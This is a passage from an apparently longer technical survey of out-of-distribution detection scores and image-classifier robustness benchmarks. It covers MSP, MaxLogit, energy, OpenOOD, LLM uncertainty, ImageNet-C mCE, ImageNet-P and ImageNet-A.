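$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

and a lower energy means a more familiar input. (The general formula also has a temperature, which is 1 here.) The table compares two sets of logits that differ only because the second set is 10 higher throughout.

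| Score | Logits 5, 2, 1 | Logits 15, 12, 11 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Softmax with T = 10 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| MaxLogit | 5 | 15 |
| Energy | −5.07 | −15.07 |

The MSP can't separate these inputs at any temperature, but MaxLogit and energy both score the second as much more familiar. That helps only if familiar inputs produce larger logits, which has to be tested by experiment.

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed MaxLogit because the MSP works poorly when many categories are similar, as with ImageNet's dog breeds. A clear photograph of a dog might get logits of 12 for each of two breeds and 1 for a third category, which gives a top probability of 50%. An unfamiliar object with logits of 5, 4 and 4 has a top probability of 58%. The MSP therefore ranks the dog as more anomalous than the unfamiliar object,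 while MaxLogit ranks them correctly because it compares their highest logits, 12 and 5.

In line with this explanation, using MaxLogit instead of the MSP raised the average AUROC only from 90.1% to 90.2% on CIFAR-10, but from 76% to 86% for a network trained on the 365 scene categories of Places365. Much of the Places365 gain came from computer-generated blobs, on which the AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On real scenes from categories outside the training set, it rose only from 61% to 64%.

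MaxLogit has a drawback for the 2016 paper's other task, predicting errors. If a network gives two breeds similar probabilities, there is a real chance that it will choose the wrong one. A top probability of 50% warns of this, but a high maximum logit does not. Ignoring uncertainty between classes can therefore make a score better at detecting unfamiliar objects but worse at predicting errors.

The 2019 paper also introduced a benchmark for finding unfamiliar objects in street scenes. Earlier test sets had pasted objects into photographs, and mismatched lighting could reveal them. Hendrycks and colleagues instead placed objects in a simulated city and rendered the whole scene together, so the lighting and orientation were consistent.

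In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), Liu, Owens and colleagues made a more theoretical case for the energy score. The logarithm of the MSP equals the maximum logit plus the energy. For familiar inputs the maximum logit tends to be high and the energy low, so adding them cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 picture and a house number had top probabilities of 1.00 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

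On six unfamiliar datasets, the energy score cut a CIFAR-10 network's average miss rate from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the datasets, one of which was texture images, where it dropped from 88.5% to 85.2%. The method therefore helped mostly at one strict threshold. Its scores also resemble MaxLogit's, because with K categories the negative energy always lies between the maximum logit and that logit plus log K, and it is close to the maximum logit when one category dominates.

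### Testing every method the same way

The results so far come from papers that each proposed a method and chose the tests for it. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) complained that confusing terms, inconsistent datasets and faulty practices across hundreds of papers had made the field's progress hard to track. Even the metric FPR95 has two meanings. Liu and colleagues measured how many unfamiliar pictures were accepted when 95% of familiar ones were accepted, whereas the Outlier Exposure paper measured how many familiar inputs were flagged when 95% of unfamiliar ones were detected.

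OpenOOD is a shared set of tests and code. Version 1.5 covers nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K and sorts unfamiliar test sets into "near" and "far". For CIFAR-10, near sets contain photographs of other objects, and far sets include digits and textures. Zhang and colleagues found no clear way to define nearness by meaning for ImageNet's 1,000 varied categories, so they sorted its test sets by how difficult they were for detectors. The lower scores on ImageNet's near sets are therefore partly a result of the sorting method.

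They also reserved separate unfamiliar categories for tuning, so methods don't get the kind of advance knowledge that had helped ODIN. The first version of OpenOOD had needed fixing because some categories that methods could use as training outliers also appeared in the test, which turned detection into ordinary classification.

A supposedly unfamiliar test set may also contain familiar objects. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because the images overlapped with CIFAR categories. When such images stay in, a detector loses points for correctly accepting them. If they made up a tenth of an unfamiliar set, even a perfect detector could expect an AUROC of only 95%, and a worse detector that rejected unusual images of familiar objects, such as dogs, might score higher. Julian Bitterwolf and colleagues made NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class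 Objects", to avoid this. They selected its 5,879 images by hand, and OpenOOD uses it as one of two near sets for ImageNet. The other, SSB-hard, has 49,000 images from 980 categories.

Zhang and colleagues found no single method that performed best across datasets. Tajwar and colleagues had already argued in 2021 that detection methods were inconsistent from one dataset to another. In 2025, Li and colleagues wrote that simple approaches such as the MSP still tend to match the best results, even on more carefully built benchmarks. After eight years, the MSP still has no reliable replacement unless the user knows roughly what unfamiliar inputs to expect, in which case they can often choose a better method.

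OpenOOD v1.5 also includes a stricter test, called full-spectrum detection, that counts blurred or restyled pictures of known categories as familiar. A detector trained on dogs but not telephones should accept a picture of a dog in fog and still reject one of a telephone. This reverses a choice in the 2016 paper, which counted English speech with background noise as unfamiliar. All current methods did much worse on the full-spectrum test than on the standard one. Training on altered copies of images helped on both.

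### Is uncertainty a measure of unfamiliarity?

Li and colleagues don't think better scores or cleaner datasets can solve the problem. Like Boult and colleagues in 2019, they distinguish doubt about which known label to assign from unfamiliarity with the input. But they tested many more methods, and showed that a model can be unsure how to label a familiar input or have little doubt about an unfamiliar one.

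A classifier can be highly confident about an unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. It labeled many of the dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it had for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated those dogs from the trucks.

Scores based on the distance between features have the same weakness. Another network learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, but its training never required it to learn what makes a dog different from a cat. When Li and colleagues tested it on dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 54%.

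A familiar input can also be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several categories, which makes a network's predictions uncertain even though it trained on that dataset. When Li and colleagues used these photographs as the familiar examples, uncertainty scores separated them from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 60%.

They tested 14 ImageNet models on three unfamiliar datasets. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the MSP missed 66.5% of unfamiliar pictures on average, and MaxLogit, energy and another common score each missed more than 60%. The MSP still did better than guessing, which would miss 95%.

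Defenders of these methods have several possible replies, and Li and colleagues tested most of them:

- **Add a "none of these" category.** They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then recognized bottles and cans as "other", since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known categories.
- **Measure disagreement among many plausible models.** This kind of uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, because the data leave fewer models plausible. Unfamiliar objects don't become rarer in the process, and in their experiment detection got worse with more data.
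- **Estimate how common an input is.** This is the theoretical appeal of the energy score, which Liu and colleagues linked to the probability density of the data. Suppose familiar data cluster around 0 and unfamiliar data around 2, with the same spread. A perfect density model rates 2 and −2 as equally rare, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. The answer depends on what the unfamiliar data look like, which the familiar data alone don't reveal.
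- **Use larger models trained on more data.** This does help, since such models learn more features than one classification task requires. Li and colleagues still found overlap in the largest model they tested. They trained a simple classifier on its features, with access to both familiar and unfamiliar examples, and its AUROC still fell more than 5 points short of perfect.

The last result is weaker than they suggest, because their classifier could only draw a flat boundary between the two groups. A more flexible one might have separated the groups better, so the remaining error may not be irreducible, as they call it. Still, a detector without access to unfamiliar examples did considerably worse than this classifier, so much of the difficulty is in knowing which features to use. Features that helped most with one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, which fits the shifting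 rankings in OpenOOD.

The MSP also has a practical defense, because users often care more about mistakes than about where an input came from. In one of their tests, for example, Li and colleagues used a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and treated sentence pairs drawn from image captions as unfamiliar. The MSP missed 95.6% of these pairs, which is no better than guessing. But like the product reviews in the 2016 tests, the pairs still have right answers, so accepting them may have been the right decision.

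Li and colleagues partly agree, since they advise developers to decide whether a system should cope with a change or flag it. Their objection rules out treating the MSP as a measure of unfamiliarity, and it means that a good score on one set of strange pictures doesn't guarantee a good score on another. But the MSP could still be useful as a warning sign that takes little computation when a system has nothing better.

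### Vision-language and large language models

A vision-language model such as CLIP learns from pictures paired with text. Users can turn it into a classifier by giving it the category names, and it then applies the softmax to scores for how well a picture matches each name. In Li and colleagues' tests with the MSP, a large CLIP model had a miss rate of 69% on ImageNet-OOD, a set of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories, compared with 77% for ResNet-50.

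*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes replacing MCM, a softmax score for these models, with LogitGap, the average gap between the top logit and all the others. The same quantity determines ODIN's ranking at very high temperatures, so the idea goes back to 2017. The paper proves that LogitGap beats MCM when the temperature is above 2(K − 1), or 1,998 for 1,000 categories. But the earlier analysis of ODIN implies that the two scores rank pictures almost identically at such temperatures, so the theorem doesn't show that the gain is large.

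Large language models also end in a softmax, which gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In a multiple-choice test, the answer is a single token such as "B", so the MSP applies almost unchanged. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the MSP as a baseline for four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and calls it the current state of the art. The questions come from MMLU, a multi-subject knowledge test that Hendrycks and others published in 2020.

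Longer answers cause a version of the dog-breed problem. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" mean the same thing but begin with different tokens, so a model can assign high probability to one answer overall but divide it among several wordings. One remedy, called semantic entropy, is to generate several answers and measure how much their meanings differ. To reduce the computing cost, *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) estimates uncertainty from only the token probabilities of the most likely answers.

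A score's performance depends heavily on which probability it uses. In one comparison in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a score based on the maximum token probability had an AUROC of 48%, slightly worse than guessing. The probability of the whole answer reached 68%, and perplexity, which averages over the answer's tokens and so doesn't penalize long answers, reached 71%. BSDetector, a more complex method, reached 72%. Asking models to state their confidence in words gave 58% in one test and 55% in another.

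Most of this work continues the 2016 paper's attempt to predict errors rather than its attempt to detect unfamiliar inputs. It is hard to define an unfamiliar input for a model trained on much of the web, but such a model still can't answer every question. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether a score computed before the model generates any text can separate the questions the model can answer from those it can't. The paper evaluates these scores by AUROC, as Hendrycks and Gimpel did.

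## 2018 to 2019: ImageNet-C and accuracy on corrupted photographs

It is more useful for a classifier to label a picture of a dog in fog correctly than just to flag it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018) proposed a standard way to measure how often classifiers label such pictures correctly. Its dataset ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet validation photographs that a program has degraded with noise, blur, simulated weather or digital processing. The 2019 revision kept ImageNet-C but replaced the draft's other dataset with a new one.

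Hendrycks and Dietterich presented ImageNet-C partly as a way to show which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical uses. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, supported the work with a grant.

### Earlier tests on degraded speech and photographs

Speech researchers had shared a test of this kind since 2000. Aurora 2 contains recordings of spoken digits with added noise from subways, restaurants, airports and similar places. The speech ranges from 100 times as powerful as the noise (20 decibels) to about a third as powerful (−5 decibels). ISLRN's catalog entry *AURORA Project Database 2.0* (2014) lists a test set whose noises don't match those in the training data, which guards against methods that only learn particular noises. Droppo, Deng and Acero (2001), in *Evaluation of the SPLICE Algorithm on the Aurora2 Database*, reduced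 a recognizer's word errors by 66% for noises they had used to tune their method and by 57% for other noises.

Vision researchers had already run several separate studies of degraded images. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016) tested four networks on 10,000 ImageNet validation images with five kinds of degradation. Blur and noise did the most damage, while JPEG compression had little effect until the quality was very low. With strong noise, average accuracy fell below 20%, although people could still recognize the images easily.

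In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) measured the gap in accuracy between networks and people in a laboratory. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 everyday categories. A small amount of noise cut the accuracy of VGG-16, a 16-layer network, from 89.9% to 44.0%, while people's accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 75.1%.

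The obvious remedy is to train on degraded images, but early studies disagreed about how much this helps. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) trained VGG-16 further on a mix of sharp and out-of-focus images. Its top-5 accuracy on badly out-of-focus images rose from 61% to 87%, close to its 91% on sharp ones. On types of blur it had not trained on, the results were mixed. Accuracy rose from 69% to 81% on images with simulated camera shake, but fell from 83% to 81% on images with sideways motion blur. Training on camera shake instead improved accuracy on both of the other types. Hendrycks and Dietterich summarized the study as showing that training on one type of blur isn't enough to generalize to others, which is more pessimistic than these results warrant.

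Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, found that people were better than neural networks at recognizing dogs in blurred and noisy pictures, even after the networks had trained on the same kind of distortion. But the training set had only 250 pictures of ten breeds, which gave the networks little to learn from.

With far more training data, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, got networks to beat people on the exact distortion used in training. The networks did much less well on other distortions. One trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to a person. A high score from a network trained on a benchmark's own distortions would therefore show very little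 about how it handles new ones.

These studies used different images, networks, noise strengths and scores, so it was hard to tell whether a new method beat an old one. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a common dataset to prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking".

### Fifteen corruptions at five strengths

ImageNet-C has 15 corruptions in four groups. The noise group contains Gaussian noise, which occurs in dim light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, a color version of salt-and-pepper noise. The blur group imitates the effects of an out-of-focus lens, frosted glass, a moving camera and a camera rushing toward the object. The weather group contains snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness. The digital group contains changes in contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

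Each corruption comes in five severities, from barely visible to severe enough to ruin the picture. The program applies all 75 combinations to each of the 50,000 validation images, producing 3.75 million test pictures. Where possible, it varies the corruption from picture to picture, so that no two have the same fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich did not measure how many of the pictures people can still recognize, so nobody knew what score a classifier as good as a person would get.

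Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute the corrupted pictures as JPEG files and ask researchers to use these instead of recomputing the corruptions, so that everyone tests on the same images. Researchers can still prepare the files differently before testing. RobustBench, another project that ranks models on ImageNet-C, corrected how it resized and cropped the pictures in May 2022, according to the software directory Ecosyste.ms.

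Other versions of the test use small CIFAR images for quick experiments. They are a doubtful substitute, since Hendrycks and Dietterich warned in their draft that results on 32-by-32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

The draft barred researchers from training networks on any of the 75 test corruptions, because the aim was to measure how classifiers cope with new kinds of damage, as people cope with a new Instagram filter. Hendrycks and Dietterich softened the ban in the 2019 paper, which discourages such training and tells researchers to state whether they did it. Researchers may freely train on other distortions, such as uniform noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied one extra corruption per group for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and altered color saturation.

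Even when training on the 15 corruptions is banned, researchers can still choose, over the years, whichever methods happen to score well on them. In 2022 RobustBench added another set, 3D Common Corruptions, partly to check whether models had overfitted to ImageNet-C in this way.

### The average case and the worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich defined corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\left(f(c(x)) = y\right)\right]$$

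Here D is the training distribution, c is a corruption (such as fog of a certain strength) and c(x) is the corrupted picture. The formula takes the classifier's accuracy under each corruption and averages these accuracies, giving each corruption a weight that approximates how often it occurs in the world. They contrasted this with a common definition of adversarial robustness:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P_{(x,y)\sim D}\left(f(x+\delta) = y\right)$$

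Here δ is the most harmful change the attacker can make to the pixels while keeping its size below a small budget b. As written, the formula applies the same δ to every picture, but attackers usually tailor δ to each picture, which lowers accuracy further.

The average depends heavily on the weights. Suppose a classifier is right about 70% of foggy pictures and 30% of noisy ones. If nine in ten degraded pictures are foggy and the rest are noisy, its corruption robustness is 66%, but if fog and noise are equally common, it is 50%. Nobody had measured how often the 15 corruptions really occur, and the frequencies would differ between a harbor camera and a hospital scanner. ImageNet-C weights its corruptions equally, so its score is only a proxy for corruption robustness as defined.

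### From error rates to mCE

Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet mislabels 92.3% of pictures with impulse noise but only 56.5% of those with altered brightness. To put the corruptions on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided a classifier's errors by AlexNet's:

$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

E is the top-1 error of classifier f on corruption c at severity s. The result is the Corruption Error, and its average over the 15 corruptions is the mean Corruption Error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and a worse classifier scores higher.

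The table gives the figures for ResNet-50, along with a relative version of the score.

| Corruption | AlexNet's error | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80% | 104% |
| Shot noise | 89.4% | 82% | 107% |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 83% | 107% |
| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 75% | 97% |
| Frosted glass blur | 82.6% | 89% | 126% |
| Motion blur | 78.6% | 78% | 107% |
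| Zoom blur | 79.8% | 80% | 110% |
| Snow | 86.7% | 78% | 101% |
| Frost | 82.7% | 75% | 97% |
| Fog | 81.9% | 66% | 79% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57% | 62% |
| Contrast | 85.3% | 71% | 89% |
| Elastic stretching | 64.6% | 85% | 146% |
| Pixelation | 71.8% | 77% | 111% |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77% | 132% |

The 15 rounded Corruption Errors average 76.9%. The published mCE is 76.7% because Hendrycks and Dietterich averaged the unrounded values. ResNet-50 mislabels about 61% of corrupted pictures, compared with 23.9% of clean ones. The mCE is higher than 61% because each Corruption Error is ResNet-50's error rate divided by AlexNet's, so multiplying by AlexNet's error gives ResNet-50's own rate.

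### Why the relative score can get worse

A classifier can improve its mCE simply by becoming better at recognizing objects in general. To isolate the damage that corruption does, the relative Corruption Error counts only the errors a classifier makes beyond its error on clean pictures:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

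On JPEG compression, ResNet-50 does better than AlexNet on one score and worse on the other. Compression raises AlexNet's error from 43.5% to 60.7%, or about 17 points, and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to about 47%, or about 23 points. ResNet-50 still makes fewer mistakes on the compressed pictures, so its Corruption Error is 77%. But it loses more accuracy than AlexNet, so its relative Corruption Error is 132%. The relative mCE is the average of the relative Corruption Errors for all 15 corruptions.

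### Results from AlexNet to ResNeXt

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5% | 123.3% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 103.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4% | 84.6% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
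| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

The mCE fell by almost a quarter from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but the relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the gains mostly reflected better accuracy on clean pictures and that corruption robustness had barely changed. They wrote, "Thus our 'superhuman' classifiers are decidedly subhuman." Hendrycks and Dietterich had no human scores on ImageNet-C, so their comparison with people rests on the earlier laboratory studies.

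Their conclusion about robustness also depends on how one measures lost accuracy. On average, corruption lowers accuracy by about 35 percentage points for AlexNet and 37 for ResNet-50. But AlexNet classifies only 56.5% of clean pictures correctly, so it has less accuracy to lose. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, divided a network's accuracy on corrupted pictures by its accuracy on clean ones. For the ImageNet-C figures, this ratio is about 37% for AlexNet and 51% for ResNet-50, a considerable improvement. Neither measure is clearly the right one, so "barely changed" is accurate for points lost but too strong as a general verdict.

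DenseNet and ResNeXt did better by either standard. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers. A ResNeXt block sends its input along several parallel paths and adds up the results. DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean pictures but has a lower mCE, an advantage that the standard ImageNet score would not have shown. In both families, the larger network was more robust. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggested that corruption robustness might be a better measure of future progress than clean error, though they based this on only a handful of designs.

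They also tested the opposite idea, that a simpler network would generalize better. CondenseNet, a small network for mobile devices, had a clean error of 26.3% and an mCE of 80.8%, and a still smaller version did worse on both.

### Ways to lower the score

Hendrycks and Dietterich made a ResNet-50 more robust with histogram equalization, a standard way of adjusting contrast. The version they used spreads out the brightness values within each small region of a picture, which makes faint details easier to see. They trained the network for only five more passes through the data, on pictures processed this way. Its mCE fell from 76.7% to 74.5%, and its clean error also fell slightly.

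Stylized training helped more. Robert Geirhos and others had repainted ImageNet photographs in the styles of other images, so that a cat keeps its shape but loses its fur texture. They wanted networks to rely less on texture, which noise and blur easily destroy. A ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and stylized pictures had an mCE of 69.3%. Hendrycks and Dietterich's table of later results lists its clean error as 25.4%, about a point and a half higher than an ordinary ResNet-50's. The table also shows lower mCEs for later training methods, such as AugMix. ImageNet-C could not settle whether such gains carry over to changes that occur naturally, and researchers soon disagreed about it.

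Two networks that process a picture at several scales at once, MSDNet and a Multigrid network, scored 73.6% and 73.3%, although both made slightly more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images. The Multigrid network handled noise especially well. Hendrycks and Dietterich thought that processing the whole object alongside its details helps a network ignore distracting pixels.

Running a denoising program on the pictures before classification worsened ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 82.1%, probably because the program also smoothed away fine details in pictures that had no noise. A test with noise alone might have made the program look useful. "Stability training", which teaches a network to give similar probabilities for a clean picture and a noisy copy, also failed to lower the mCE at any setting tested. These failures are good evidence for using many corruptions in one test.

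### Equal weights and the AlexNet denominator

Laugros and colleagues objected that ImageNet-C has three noises and four blurs but no rotations, shifts or partly hidden objects. To see whether the noises measured the same thing, they trained networks on one noise and tested them on others. Under salt-and-pepper noise, an ordinary network kept 79% of its accuracy, while one trained on speckle noise kept 96%. Training on one blur also helped with all the others, so they included only one noise and one blur in their own benchmark.

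This seems to contradict the finding of Geirhos and colleagues that a network trained on one type of noise failed on another. The strength of the noise and the difficulty of the task may explain the difference. Laugros and colleagues used distortions that reduced an ordinary network's accuracy by about a fifth, and only five broad categories, such as birds and fish. Geirhos and colleagues used 16 categories and noise strong enough to reduce networks' accuracy to chance.

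If similar noises do overlap, researchers can partly get around the rule against training on the test corruptions. They can train on speckle noise and Gaussian blur, which aren't among the 15, and may improve on the three noises and four blurs that make up almost half the score. A general gain and a gain on noise and blur alone can produce the same mCE, so the errors on all 15 corruptions are worth checking as well as their average.

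The duplicates make little difference to comparisons between ordinary networks. If the noise group kept only Gaussian noise and the blur group kept only defocus blur, ResNet-50's average in the table would be 74.1% instead of 76.9%.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors also makes mistakes on some corruptions count more than mistakes on others. One percentage point of error on brightness changes the mCE about 1.6 times as much as one point on impulse noise, because AlexNet's error on brightness is much lower. The effect on ResNet-50 is again small. Dividing its average error by AlexNet's average error gives about 77%, almost the same as the published mCE. AlexNet has the advantage of being a fixed and familiar reference, so an mCE from 2018 can be compared directly with one from years later.

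The choice of AlexNet as the baseline distorts the relative score more, because that score divides by AlexNet's loss of accuracy. The loss is 49 points for impulse noise but 13 for brightness and 17 for JPEG compression, so small differences on the mild corruptions produce large ratios. SqueezeNet, a compact network with about AlexNet's accuracy, has a relative mCE of 117.9%. Its relative Corruption Error for JPEG compression is 229%, and without that entry its average would be about 110%.

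### Icons-50, the dataset that was dropped

The 2018 draft paired ImageNet-C with Icons-50, a set of 10,000 icons in 50 classes from companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft. Hendrycks and Dietterich used Icons-50 to test "surface variation", meaning changes that leave an object clean and recognizable but unlike the training examples.

In the style test, networks trained on every company's icons except Microsoft's and then had to classify Microsoft's. A ResNet got 58.3% right, a ResNeXt 51.8% and a DenseNet 48.5%. All three scored above 97% when the test icons were other versions of icons in styles they had trained on, so a lack of training data does not explain the failure. In another test, the networks had to recognize new kinds of a class they had trained on, such as ducks after training on other birds, and got between 57% and 60% right.

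DenseNet and ResNeXt beat ResNet on corrupted photographs but lost to it on unfamiliar styles. The networks tested on icons were smaller and trained on tiny pictures, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason not to treat robustness as a single quality. The 2019 paper left out Icons-50 and covered unseen kinds in an appendix, using ImageNet photographs. Hendrycks later returned to changes of style with ImageNet-R.

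### ImageNet-P and unstable answers

The dataset that took the place of Icons-50, ImageNet-P, consists of short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by tilting, brightening or growing. The main score is the flip probability, the chance that the classifier's top answer changes between neighboring frames. For m sequences of n frames each, it is

$$\text{FP} = \frac{\text{number of neighboring pairs with different top answers}}{m(n-1)}$$

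The denominator is the total number of neighboring pairs, because each sequence of n frames contains n − 1 of them. Noise has no natural order in time, so for noise sequences each frame is compared with the first one instead. As with ImageNet-C, dividing by AlexNet's figures and averaging gives a summary score, the mean flip rate.

When a picture gradually changed size, ResNet-18's prediction changed between neighboring frames 15.6% of the time, which would be nearly five changes in a sequence of 31 frames. The score ignores whether predictions are correct, so a classifier that gave every image the same label would get a perfect zero. It is informative only alongside accuracy, and the two can rank models differently. VGG-19 had a lower mean flip rate than ResNet-18 (66.9% against 72.8%) but a higher mCE.

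Adversarial logit pairing is a defense against attackers that trains a network to produce similar logits for a picture and an adversarially altered copy. Other researchers had already found attacks that bypassed it, but on a smaller, 200-category version of ImageNet-P, it reduced a ResNet-50's flip probability by 41% relative to the undefended network. It improved results across noise, blur, weather and digital changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich argued that the successful attacks were not a decisive reason to dismiss the method.

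Laugros and colleagues concluded from experiments that robustness to attacks and robustness to common changes are independent. This is compatible with the flip-probability result, because they measured how much accuracy a network keeps, while flip probability measures how often its prediction changes.

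## 2019: ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, images chosen because a classifier fails on them

The corruptions in ImageNet-C are all generated by a program, but real photographs can be hard to classify in ways nobody has thought to program. To find such photographs, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded huge numbers of pictures, removed those a ResNet-50 classifier labeled correctly, and picked 7,500 of the rest by hand for a test set called ImageNet-A. A companion set, ImageNet-O, has 2,000 pictures of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those categories with high confidence.

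This method, called adversarial filtration, builds a test set by keeping only the examples that a chosen model gets wrong. The selection is the only adversarial step, because the method doesn't change any pixels, unlike the attacks that Szegedy and colleagues studied.

Hendrycks and colleagues argued that ImageNet's test photographs tend to be simple, clear close-ups, and that a classifier can get many of them right for the wrong reason, such as identifying a cow by the green pasture behind it. Discarding every picture the classifier gets right also removes the ones it solves with such a shortcut.

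### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

Hendrycks and his coauthors first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories so that confusing any two would be a glaring mistake. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle reveals more about a classifier than mixing up Norwich and Norfolk terriers. They also avoided rare categories such as "snow leopard", products that had changed a lot since 2012 such as "iPod", and common backdrops such as "valley".

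Hendrycks and his coauthors then collected photographs that users had already labeled on sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. ImageNet's test set was too small, since the first round of filtering would have left some categories with no pictures. The table shows the process for the dragonfly category.

| Step | Dragonfly photographs left |
|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
| Delete those that the ResNet-50s recognize | 8,925 |
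| Limit repeated mistakes | 1,452 |
| Select by hand | 80 |

Two ResNet-50s did the first round of filtering. Both had been trained on all of ImageNet-1K. One had then been trained further on the 200 categories, while the other was used without its logits for the remaining 800. The networks classified ten crops of each photograph, and a correct answer on any crop was enough to remove the photograph. A photograph was also removed if either network gave the right category a probability above 15%. For example, a dragonfly photograph would be removed if a network gave "lynx" 40% and "dragonfly" 35%, even though the network's answer was wrong.

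Some mistakes, such as confusing Persian cats and lynxes, came up far too often, so the second round allowed each mistake at most 15 times. If a mistake means a particular wrong label for a particular category, the 1,452 remaining dragonfly images must have at least 97 different wrong labels among them.

Graduate students who had memorized the categories then spent several months choosing clear pictures that each showed only one of them. They could have chosen hundreds more pictures of dragonflies with more time. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that their graduate students could label about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. That is a reasonable target for a classifier that knows the categories, but a casual viewer would probably do worse.

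### Mistakes that other networks share

ResNet-50 fails on ImageNet-A because the pictures were chosen from those it misclassified, and the downloadable version of the network scores 0%. It is more informative to test whether networks that weren't used in the selection fail too. Suppose two classifiers each mislabel 10% of photographs. The second will correctly label 90% of the pictures that fooled the first if their mistakes are unrelated, and none of them if their mistakes are identical.

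The classifiers failed on almost all of the ImageNet-A images. DenseNet-121 scored 2.2% and VGG-19 scored 2.1%, while ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on normal ImageNet pictures of the same 200 categories. Random guessing would score 0.5%. A ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch scored 2.17%, so the failures weren't specific to the two networks used to filter the images. They had reason to doubt in advance that the failures would carry over to other networks, because questions that fooled the language model BERT had not reliably fooled GPT-1, a weaker one.

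They then tried to raise the score by changing the training method, the data or the network. The table shows some of the results. The paper first appeared in 2019, but the DeiT results come from a later revision.

| Network or training method | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50, stylized pictures | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 3.8% |
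| ResNet-50, CutMix | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on ImageNet-21K | 11.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| Res2Net-50 | 14.6% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-small | 19.1% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

The first group of methods changes the training pictures. Adversarial training uses pictures that an attack has altered, AugMix blends several altered copies of a picture, and CutMix pastes part of one picture into another. CutMix helped most, adding about 5 points. Stylized training had helped ResNet-50 considerably on ImageNet-C, but it added only 0.13 points on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that ImageNet-A can expose methods that help with synthetic damage but not with other kinds of distribution shift.

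Training first on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million pictures in roughly 21,000 categories, raised the score by 9 points. Training first on Places365, a large set of scenes, lowered it to 1.6%, although other researchers had found that scene classifiers learn noticeably different features.

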